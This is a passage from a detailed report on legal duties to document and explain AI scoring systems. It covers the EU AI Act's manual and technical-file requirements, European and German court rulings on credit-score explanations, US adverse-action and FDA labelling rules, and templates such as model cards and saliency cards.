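| (d) Human oversight, including technical help with interpreting the output | "A person should review every decision." | "An officer must check the documents behind every score from 0.40 to 0.60, and can overrule any score by recording a reason. The screen marks missing entries in red." |
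| (e) Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | "Install updates promptly." | "We support this version until 31 December 2030. Compare scores with repayments every three months, and stop using the model if more than 4% of approved borrowers default." |
| (f) Logs, "where relevant" | "Logs are available." | "Each score creates a record of the time, the inputs, the model version, the explanation and the officer's decision. Appendix B explains every field." |

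The oversight entry is the hardest to write well. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted to know when to override a model, and telling them to review every decision does not help. The entry on planned changes affects explanations. After the January retraining, an explanation from December describes a model the bank no longer uses, so the log has to record the model version.

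Article 13 requires the provider to report the model's error rates but doesn't limit them. A manual that accurately describes a poor model can therefore meet the article, so the bank still has to decide whether the model is good enough to buy.

### The technical documentation

The file for the authorities is much longer. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine points, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Most of them require evidence for the statements in the manual.

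| Annex IV | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | "Credit-scoring software, latest version." | "Version 4.2, available through an API. Unlike version 4.1, it uses account balances. The instructions for use are attached." |
| 2. Design, data and testing | "A state-of-the-art model trained on high-quality data." | "Logistic regression. A random forest was 0.4 points more accurate, but officers could not check its scores. We used 310,000 loans from three lenders and removed the 2% without an income. Signed test reports are attached." |
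| 3. Performance, risks and control | "Performs well for all customers." | Error rates for each group of customers, the foreseeable harms to them, and the ways an officer can intervene. |
| 4. Why the measures of performance are suitable | "Accuracy is the industry standard." | "Only 5% of borrowers default, so overall accuracy would hide most errors. We report wrong refusals and missed defaults separately." |
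| 5. Risk management | "We take risk seriously." | "Risk 14: a missing balance counts as $0. Measure: a warning on the screen. Remaining risk: officers may ignore the warning." |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | "Regular updates." | A dated list of changes, with test results before and after each one. |
| 7. Standards applied | "Follows international standards." | "EN 18286 in full. No harmonised standard covers transparency, so we describe our own solution on pages 40 to 55." |
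| 8. Declaration of conformity | "Available on request." | A copy of the EU declaration. |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | "We listen to our customers." | "Banks send us repayment data every quarter. We investigate if defaults among approved borrowers rise by one point." |

The second point requires the most information about how the model works. The provider has to describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for, how relevant its parameters are, and the reasons for the main design choices. A firm that chose a black box must therefore explain why, but the annex doesn't explicitly require the comparison with a readable model that Rudin proposed.

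Under Annex IV, the authorities can also get figures that the bank never sees. Its third point includes accuracy for specific groups without the words "when appropriate", although the annex applies only so far as it is relevant to the system. The file must also contain the instructions for use, so an inspector can compare them with the rest of the file and see that the provider measured a 21% error rate for young borrowers but left it out of the manual.

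However, an inspector might never read the documentation. Of the uses listed in Annex III, the recitals of the amending act mention only biometric systems as currently needing an independent assessment body. The provider of a credit model does its own assessment, so the first outsider to read the documentation may be an official responding to a complaint. The amended Article 77 lets more bodies obtain it. For example, an organisation that enforces equality law can get the documentation through the market surveillance authority if it needs it for its work.

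The main change to Article 11 concerns smaller providers. According to the European Commission's amended text, small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and independent assessment bodies must accept. The companies must still cover every element of the annex. A credit model from a small firm can affect as many applicants as one from a large firm, so any detail the form leaves out could matter just as much.

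### Does the Act require an explanation tool?

If the firm sells the bank a random forest without SHAP or any other way to explain a score, Article 13 can be read to mean either that the firm has broken the law or that it has not.

On the narrower reading, the firm only has to describe whatever capabilities the system has to explain its output. Item (iv) covers these capabilities "where applicable", so a firm has nothing to describe if its system lacks them. The item also appears in a list of what a document must contain, which is an odd place for a duty to build something. Article 14, on human oversight, also refers to the interpretation tools available without prescribing any.

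The verbs also support this reading. Item (iv) uses "explain", while item (vii) and the general duty in Article 13(1) use "interpret". An officer can interpret a score of 0.31 by knowing that 80% of borrowers with that score repay, without knowing why this applicant got it. Article 13(1) also links the required degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and the applicant's right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter.

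On the broader reading, the firm has to build in some means of explanation. Article 13(1) requires the provider to design the system itself so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, without the qualification "where applicable". Item (d), which also lacks this qualification, requires the manual to cover the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output, and Annex IV requires the provider to assess which of these measures are "needed". An officer who can't find out whether a refusal rests on a mistyped figure arguably can't use the score appropriately.

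Supporters of the broader reading can also cite item (vii), on how to interpret the output, which contains "where applicable" too. If those words let a provider opt out, it could sell a scoring system without telling anyone what the scores mean, which would contradict Article 13(1). On this argument, whether an item applies must depend on the kind of system, not on what the provider chose to build. Sovrano and colleagues come close to this position, since they regard laws such as the AI Act as implicitly requiring explainable AI.

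As the broader reading holds, Article 13(1) binds the provider whatever the manual contains. But the article requires a result and doesn't specify a tool for achieving it. A firm could achieve the result by publishing the credit formula, or by giving officers a page where they can change an entry and see the new score. For the random forest, good error rates and a clear account of what each score means might be enough. A system that offered none of these would be much harder to defend.

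The Commission may give an official answer before the duties apply, because the Act requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. The draft it published in May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the duties will come later, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Guidelines don't bind the courts, which will make the final decision.

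Even if the broader reading prevails, it might not help the bank much. The firm could comply by adding SHAP values to each score, and Günther and colleagues proved that these can be uninformative unless the firm also discloses more about the model.

### Scoring the tools against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten tools by how well they fit the Act. A lawyer on the team first worked out which properties each provision requires of an explanation, and the team grouped these into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Article 86, for example, calls for short explanations because an applicant has to read them, while Annex IV calls for detailed ones.

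The team then marked each tool from 1 to 5 on every property and combined the marks:

$$w_p(a,r)=\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,\text{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}, \qquad S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_r|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{R}_r} w_p(a,r)$$

In these formulas, a is the tool, r is the provision, p is a category and s is a property within that category. Score(a, s) is the tool's mark for the property divided by 5. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the law only partly requires. The first formula averages the marks within a category, and the second averages the results across the categories that the provision requires.

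Under Article 86, anchors, which are rules sufficient to keep a decision in place, get 4 out of 5 for including only relevant features and 3 for omitting none, so their faithfulness score is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. For robustness, they get 1 for stability, which is mandatory, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which is partly required and so has half the weight. Their robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.33. They get 5 for brevity, or 1.00. The average of the three categories is 0.68.

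A tool gets no score for a provision if it doesn't explain what the provision requires. Partial dependence describes the whole model, so it can't explain a single refusal under Article 86. LIME, anchors and DiCE explain single cases, so they can't supply the general description that Annex IV requires.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13–14 (manual and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
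| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |
| Article 86 (explanation to the applicant) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

RuleSHAP extracts if-then rules from a model and uses SHAP values to choose among them. SHAP comes first in every ranking, mainly because it gets 5 out of 5 for both of the main faithfulness properties. These marks are expert judgements rather than measurements. To test the ranking, the team changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order stayed the same. But the test did not change the marks, and SHAP's lead depends on them. If both faithfulness marks were 3, SHAP's score for Annex IV would fall from 0.76 to 0.67, behind RuleSHAP, partial dependence and RuleFit. It would tie with RuleSHAP for Articles 13–14 and fall just behind anchors for Article 86.

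There are good reasons to doubt at least one of the two marks. The first mark is for giving weight only to features that influence the output, which exact SHAP values in the marginal version do. The second mark is for not missing any feature that influences the output, but under the credit formula, SHAP gives an average balance a value of 0 even though the model uses it. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a further reason for doubt, so the method hardly deserves full marks for faithfulness in a manual meant to help officers use a score.

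Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They gave exact SHAP values the top marks, but warn that approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which a bank with only a login would have to use, can be less faithful. They also say that a high score isn't proof of compliance. They advise showing users simple rules or trees and keeping the SHAP analysis in the technical file. This has a serious drawback for the bank, because the officer would see the simplified account and only the authorities would see the one the team considers more faithful.

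### General-purpose models

A language model that reads loan files needs different documentation because its developer didn't build it for lending or any other single use. Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Developers must write two documents. The first is for the authorities, who can request it. Annex XI requires it to cover the model's architecture and size, the main design choices, the training process and data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it must also explain how the developer evaluated them and tried to make them misbehave.

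The other document is for companies that build products on the model. Under Annex XII, it must cover the tasks the model can perform, the acceptable uses, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex doesn't require error rates on loan decisions or any means of explaining an answer. A software firm that turns the model into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must measure the system's performance on loans itself and give the bank an Article 13 manual.

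Developers can record this information in a Model Documentation Form, which is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign the code commit to keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years. They also commit to publish contact details for requests and to send the information within 14 days to companies building on the model. They don't have to publish the form, so the bank will usually see it only if it builds its own system or its supplier passes the form on. The form serves Annexes XI and XII, although the paper links it to Annex IV. A completed form doesn't replace the technical documentation of a credit-scoring system.

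A bank that adapts a general-purpose assistant to score loans can become a provider itself, and then has to write the Annex IV file for a model it didn't develop. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the bank technical access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank should look for such a clause before it starts, because it could otherwise take on all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs.

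Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from producing either document unless the model poses systemic risk. The bank may therefore have complete access to an open-source model but little information about how its developer trained and tested it.

### The state of the standards

The Act doesn't define how much detail is enough, and the EU expects technical standards to do so. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties once the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

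On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It can help a provider make sure that someone writes the manual and keeps it up to date, but it doesn't create a presumption that the manual contains what Article 13 requires.

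EN 18229 is the most important standard for manuals, and its first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2026 it was still in development, like all the other standards. Until its reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider can't rely on it for a presumption of compliance. Point 7 of Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standard to describe in detail its own solution for meeting the requirements, so the delay gives providers more to write and makes the files that inspectors receive less uniform.

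Providers can already use ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that classifies the information people may need about an AI system, its data and its context. It would give the software firm and the bank a common vocabulary for their contract. But it doesn't specify how much a provider must disclose in each category, and following it doesn't by itself create a legal presumption of compliance.

Standards for general-purpose models are even further behind. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for these models, and it refers developers to the Code of Practice instead. Marcelin points out that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, so a developer doesn't get one by completing the Model Documentation Form.

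On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These standards will in practice determine much of what a manual must contain, so the request matters to affected people as well as to industry.

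Inspectors and banks can use checks that researchers have derived from the EU AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the law's requirements into small steps and separates two kinds of check. A control establishes that a document or procedure exists, such as a log that nobody can secretly alter. A test measures how the system behaves. One of the paper's tests is whether a model's confidence scores match its actual performance. Suppose the manual claims that 80% of borrowers who score between 0.30 and 0.35 repay. A control confirms that the manual contains this claim. To test the claim, the bank has to count how many past borrowers with scores in that range repaid.

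## Court rulings and sector rules on what counts as an explanation

The provider gives its manual to the bank, not to the applicants the bank refuses. If an applicant asks why she scored 0.31 and gets a vague answer, she can complain to a regulator or sue, and the regulator or court must then decide how much explanation is enough. European courts have decided such disputes under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. That article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

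### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her little beyond her score and the fact that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting".

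The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic to CK. The company argued that trade secrecy protected the rest, and lost in court in 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company still had to tell her. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this.

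The Vienna court had good reason to want a check on the information CK had received, which suggested that her credit standing was very good. The operator could not have refused her on the basis of that assessment.

### Why a formula is not enough

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company can't refuse because its system is too complicated to explain, since the person must at least be able to understand which of her data it used.

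The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A refusal letter breaks the law if it gives the applicant's balance as the reason when the model used her postcode, however plausible that reason sounds. The same risk arises if a language model writes the letter without a check that its reasons match what determined the decision.

The judges didn't prescribe a method, but they suggested that a national court could accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual search or an individual curve can provide that account. It would have the same weakness as those tools, because what is true for a balance of $14,000 may not be true for $15,000.

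The judges did not adopt the expert's list, and their judgment doesn't guarantee CK enough information to verify the explanation herself. Another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct, but she may need help from an authority or a court to find out whether the company applied the procedure it describes.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if granting it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that invokes secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

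An official who receives the formula and the applicant's details can recalculate the 0.31 and compare the result with the bank's letter, which is a stronger check than any the applicant could make. But a bank that bought its model may not have the formula, so its contract should require the provider to give the formula to an authority or a court on request.

### What the bank would have to write

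Neither "You did not meet our lending criteria" nor the credit formula with its three constants would satisfy the judgment. For the applicant who scored 0.31, the bank could write:

> Our system gave you a score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. We lend at 0.50 or above. The system used your yearly income ($50,000) and your account balance ($4,000). It did not use your age. A higher income or balance always raises the score. You would have scored 0.50 with $14,000 in the account and the same income, or with an income of $90,000 and the same balance. If either figure is wrong, you can send us proof. You can also tell us why you disagree and ask a loan officer to review the decision.

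The letter is easy to write because the model is simple. With a random forest, the bank could still find a balance at which the model approves her, but it couldn't write that a higher balance always helps unless the provider guaranteed it. Without that guarantee, the bank would have to warn her that the suggestion holds only for the exact figures it tested.

### How German courts have applied the ruling

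Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria turned the CJEU's suggestion into precise instructions. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), several banks had refused a woman small consumer loans after a credit bureau gave them her score. The court ordered the bureau to disclose each score, the data behind it, and what the score would have been without each piece of data. The court considered this more useful to her than a formula because it would help her avoid behaviour that lowers her score. It also found no threat to the bureau's trade secrets, since competitors could not rebuild the system from such answers.

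The court awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness, although it thought the banks would probably have refused her even if the bureau had explained everything properly.

The instructions amount to feature ablation, which means removing one input at a time and recording how the output changes. This makes sense for a list of events, because a bureau can delete a credit card or a missed payment from the file and recalculate the score. It makes less sense for an account balance, because the credit formula needs some number in its place. If the bank substitutes the average balance of $9,000, the applicant's score rises from 0.31 to 0.40, so her actual balance seems to have hurt her. If the bank substitutes $0, her score falls to 0.25, so the same balance seems to have helped her.

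If several similar pieces of data make no difference individually, the judges require the bureau to remove them together and report the combined effect. This would reveal the effect of five credit inquiries when deleting any one of them changes nothing. But it might not help the applicant with low income and low savings under the loan rule, which rejects anyone with either. Income and savings aren't similar data, so a bureau could report that each has no effect and leave her without a reason.

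In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled on a complaint about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. A woman had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her, classed as a "significantly increased to high" risk, although her file contained no missed payments. These details come from a trade-press report, PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The state's data protection commissioner had accepted SCHUFA's general description of its scoring.

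The court disagreed. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce bulletin, reports that under the ruling SCHUFA may keep its algorithm secret but must give an individual account of how it used her data, and that the commissioner must intervene. PPC Land adds that SCHUFA must rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in her data would alter the score and why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

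A ranking requires a definition of influence, even if it sounds easier to produce than Bayreuth's list of recalculated scores. Shanklin and colleagues showed that Shapley values and one-at-a-time replacement can rank the same applicant's weaknesses differently. A bureau should therefore say which method it used, because it could otherwise choose the one that produces a letter less embarrassing to the bureau.

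SCHUFA has since adopted a simpler score, which uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. According to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026), each criterion earns points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. The new score is close to the readable model that Rudin recommends, because consumers can add up the points themselves.

Publishing the points has not ended the complaints. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases its members' advice centres handled between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had fallen markedly in the changeover although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed, and SCHUFA did not always give specific reasons when they asked. People with problems are more likely to visit an advice centre, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that a table of points explains the new score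 better than the drop, which also depends on the old score.

### Who can claim an explanation

The right in Article 15(1)(h) applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit bureau's score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The bureau then owes the explanation, even if a bank formally refused the loan.

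Courts disagree about how a claimant can prove that a decision relied on a credit score. LG Bayreuth presumed that companies which pay for a score rely on it, unless the credit bureau shows otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a Bamberg court that drew a similar conclusion from the score's commercial use and from letters from banks. The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) was stricter, holding in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) that a claim against automated scoring fails if the claimant doesn't set out a decision based mainly on the score.

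Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also took the narrower view in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had found that a poor score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the judgment because the lower court had established only that such a decision was possible, not that one had affected him.

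Applicants often can't tell whether a score decided their case until someone explains it. They should therefore keep the refusal and ask the lender in writing whether it used a score, who calculated it and whether a person reviewed the result.

A bank might also try to avoid Article 15(1)(h) by having a loan officer make the final decision. Under the 2023 ruling, this probably won't work if the officer confirms every score. If the officer really weighs the case, the applicant has to rely on a different right to get an explanation.

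### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 can fill this gap because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

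Suppose an employer's software ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 30 applications before choosing five people to interview. An applicant ranked 12th could ask under Article 86 how the ranking influenced the recruiter and what other factors affected the decision. An inspection tool could help explain her rank, but it doesn't record how the recruiter used it, so the employer needs its own notes on that.

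For loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, takes precedence over Article 86. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including the logic and risks of that processing. The bank's applicant can probably rely on this directive even if an officer made the final decision.

Patients get less from Article 86, because most AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead of Annex III. Günther and colleagues give postponed dates for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 but not for Article 86, so employers should prepare to answer requests for explanations under it before those dates.

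### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, as the law firm WBK explains in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failed score, so "You scored 0.31 and needed 0.50" would not be enough.

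In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, stated that lenders must comply with the requirement to give specific reasons for denying credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB also cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation.

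The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 as one of 67 guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's general reasons were that some guidance might exceed the law and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden on companies. The withdrawal did not amend the Act or Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for complex models. Lenders must still give specific reasons, and refused applicants can still sue. But lenders have lost an official interpretation and will probably face less pressure from the federal agency.

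American law requires less detail than the European rulings do. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant moved too recently, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The letter to the applicant with the 0.31 could list "account balance" and "income" without saying what balance would have been enough.

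The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. With the credit formula, these methods can put different reasons first. The second row uses invented averages that give a score of exactly 0.50.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average balance | Her shortfall in z, income | Her shortfall in z, balance | First reason |
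|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $60,000 | $9,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Balance |
| Applicants who just passed | $80,000 | $6,500 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Income |

If a model has two inputs, the letter can list both, but if it has 20 and the letter has room for four reasons, the choice of method affects what the applicant learns. Both methods also depend on a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. A random forest has no such points, so the lender must use SHAP or another tool to calculate a substitute, which may not identify the real reasons that Regulation B requires.

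### Labels for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, mostly asks manufacturers how well a device works and for whom. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that labelling disclose the use of AI and describe the device's inputs and outputs, the data behind the model, its performance overall and in different patient groups, and its known limitations. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of these facts. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even when final, and a hospital should check which version is current before citing it in a contract.

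Some of the same content is required by law for particular types of device. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 requires the labelling to summarise the test methods, data and results. The summary must break the results down by relevant factors, such as disease stage or imaging equipment.

Such figures could have exposed the biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's trial, but only if they were broken down by age. The regulation's examples don't include age, so a hospital should ask for that breakdown.

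An explanation can also help determine whether the FDA regulates a product at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, it is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

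The condition gives developers a reason to provide explanations, but it concerns what the software is meant to enable, whether or not clinicians manage to do it. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians often followed bad advice even though they could see the basis for it. A hospital should therefore not treat the exemption as evidence that its staff will notice bad advice.

### Source attributes in health records

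Many hospital models, such as those that warn of sepsis, run inside electronic health record software. Under a 2024 US health department rule known as HTI-1, companies that want government certification for such software must give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive model they supply. These include who developed and funded the model, what it is for, which uses to avoid, which data it was trained on, how the developer tried to make it fair, how well it performed and when someone will next check it.

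The rule requires disclosure but doesn't set a standard for the model's quality. If nobody has tested a model on outside data, the information on external validation may be marked as unavailable. Knowing this is still useful to a hospital, which can decide to test the model on its own patients before using it.

The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, but in December 2025 the department proposed removing it as part of a wider deregulation programme. The requirement stays in force unless a final rule removing it takes effect, so a hospital should check the current text of 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) before relying on it. Whatever happens to the rule, the hospital can write the same 31 items into its purchase contract.

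### What a tool can supply and what only the provider can

The rules ask for different information, and an inspection tool can provide only some of it.

| Rule | What the reader should learn | What a tool can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the system used her data to reach this result | How other data would have changed the result | Provider: the procedure actually applied |
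| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The features that moved the output | Deployer: what its staff did with the output |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons for this refusal | Candidate reasons | Provider: which factors the model really scores |
| FDA labelling | How well the device works, and for which patients | Very little | Manufacturer: test data and results |
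| Health-IT source attributes | Where the model and its data come from, and who has tested it | Very little | Developer: records of training, funding and validation |

A bank with only a login can calculate much of what the first three rules require, but it needs the provider's help to confirm that the result is faithful to the model.

To measure performance by group, someone needs to know what happened to the people the model scored. The provider has this information for its test data. A bank or hospital can collect its own after a while and then calculate error rates without any explanation tool. But even someone with the model's weights generally can't work out which hospitals or lenders supplied the training records, or which records the developer removed.

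Reasons for individual decisions can't replace performance figures by group. Suppose a credit model refuses 12% of all applicants who would have repaid, but 21% of those under 25. Every refused applicant could receive a true and specific letter about her balance and income, and none of the letters would show this gap in error rates.

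## Prototype documents that tell users how to read an explanation

Laws and court rulings require providers and banks to explain AI systems but don't supply a template. Researchers and companies have designed several since 2018. The older ones describe the training data, the model or the whole system. A newer kind, the explanation card, accompanies a single explanation and states which conclusions the reader can safely draw from it.

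### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for training data. Their questions cover why developers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. One question is whether the records are a sample from a larger group and, if so, whether they represent it. An honest provider would have to say that its loan records include only people who received loans. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the datasheet, because they hope the questions will make developers reconsider their choices. They also caution that a datasheet doesn't prove what the data contain.

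Model cards describe the trained model in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggests nine sections, including intended uses, test data, and results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. The paper explains the need for combinations using a failed lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company couldn't have discriminated against Black women, since it hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers. Similarly, a credit model could have acceptable error rates for young borrowers and for self-employed borrowers, but a terrible one for young self-employed borrowers.

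A completed model card can still omit a lot. Mitchell and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to describe the training data, and they don't expect companies to reveal proprietary methods. They mention explanation tools only as optional, so a model card may contain nothing about how to read the SHAP values that accompany a score.

System cards cover the model and everything around it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, proposed them because a product often combines several models with fixed rules and human reviewers. The card starts with a diagram of the components, links to a model card for each model, and follows an example input through the system step by step. A system card could show the bank any fixed rules outside the model, which the bank can't identify by sending queries.

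Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for the system that orders posts in Instagram's feed. Meta conceded that such a card goes out of date as the system changes, and that adding or deleting a single word can make a simplified explanation false. It also worried that too much detail could help attackers.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes system cards for companies that build on other people's models, since a model card alone doesn't let them assess the risks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) organises benchmark results, and by June 2026 its database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models. A loan officer who has to read a model's explanation needs a different kind of document.

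### Saliency cards

A saliency card describes an explanation tool instead of a model. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 papers on feature attribution tools and 33 evaluations of them, and derives ten properties that users should compare. Five concern how the tool works: whether repeated runs agree, how much the result depends on settings, what access the tool needs, how much computing it takes, and how easily people can understand what its numbers represent. Three concern whether the explanation responds properly to changes in the input, in the label it explains and in the model. The last two concern reading the result: whether the tool highlights only a few features and whether the picture conveys their importance accurately.

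In medicine, an explanation tool's settings can affect patient safety. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a black picture, but black pixels on an X-ray can indicate a fracture, and the tool would mark them as unimportant. A hospital that learned from a saliency card that the results depend on the starting picture could ask the software company which one it had used.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about the cards. The eight who had used such tools had mostly picked them because they were popular. With the cards, they chose according to their needs, which often conflicted. A biologist wanted few highlighted features because colleagues had to interpret each one by hand, while a tool developer wanted to see every relevant feature to avoid missing a spurious one. The interviews suggest that people find the cards useful, but didn't measure whether the cards help them interpret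 explanations more accurately.

A saliency card for SHAP would also be the same for every applicant. The bank could learn from it that SHAP values are sometimes unstable, but not whether the values for the 0.31 output are.

### What people read into an explanation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead readers about things it doesn't specify. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom had no technical background. They saw four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted the risk of disease. For each kind, they judged one statement that could be verified or refuted from the explanation and one that couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

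When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 68% of people judged the statement correctly for feature importance and 53% did for counterfactuals. Only 39% recognised what a counterfactual left open, which was the best result among the four kinds of explanation; random guessing would have produced 33%. One open statement was that a higher body-mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. It was open because a feature-importance chart doesn't show the direction of an effect. People who misread the chart in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

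### The loan card

Günther and colleagues designed explanation cards to move the responsibility for preventing such mistakes from the reader to the provider. They begin with the bank's advice to the refused applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably make the first two of these assumptions, and perhaps the third:

| Assumption | What she concludes | What has to be true of the model |
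|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | "$15,000 would work too." | Raising the balance further never brings the score back below the cut-off |
| Stability of the counterfactual | "$14,000 will still be enough when I'm 34." | Every input within some range around the suggested one gets the loan |
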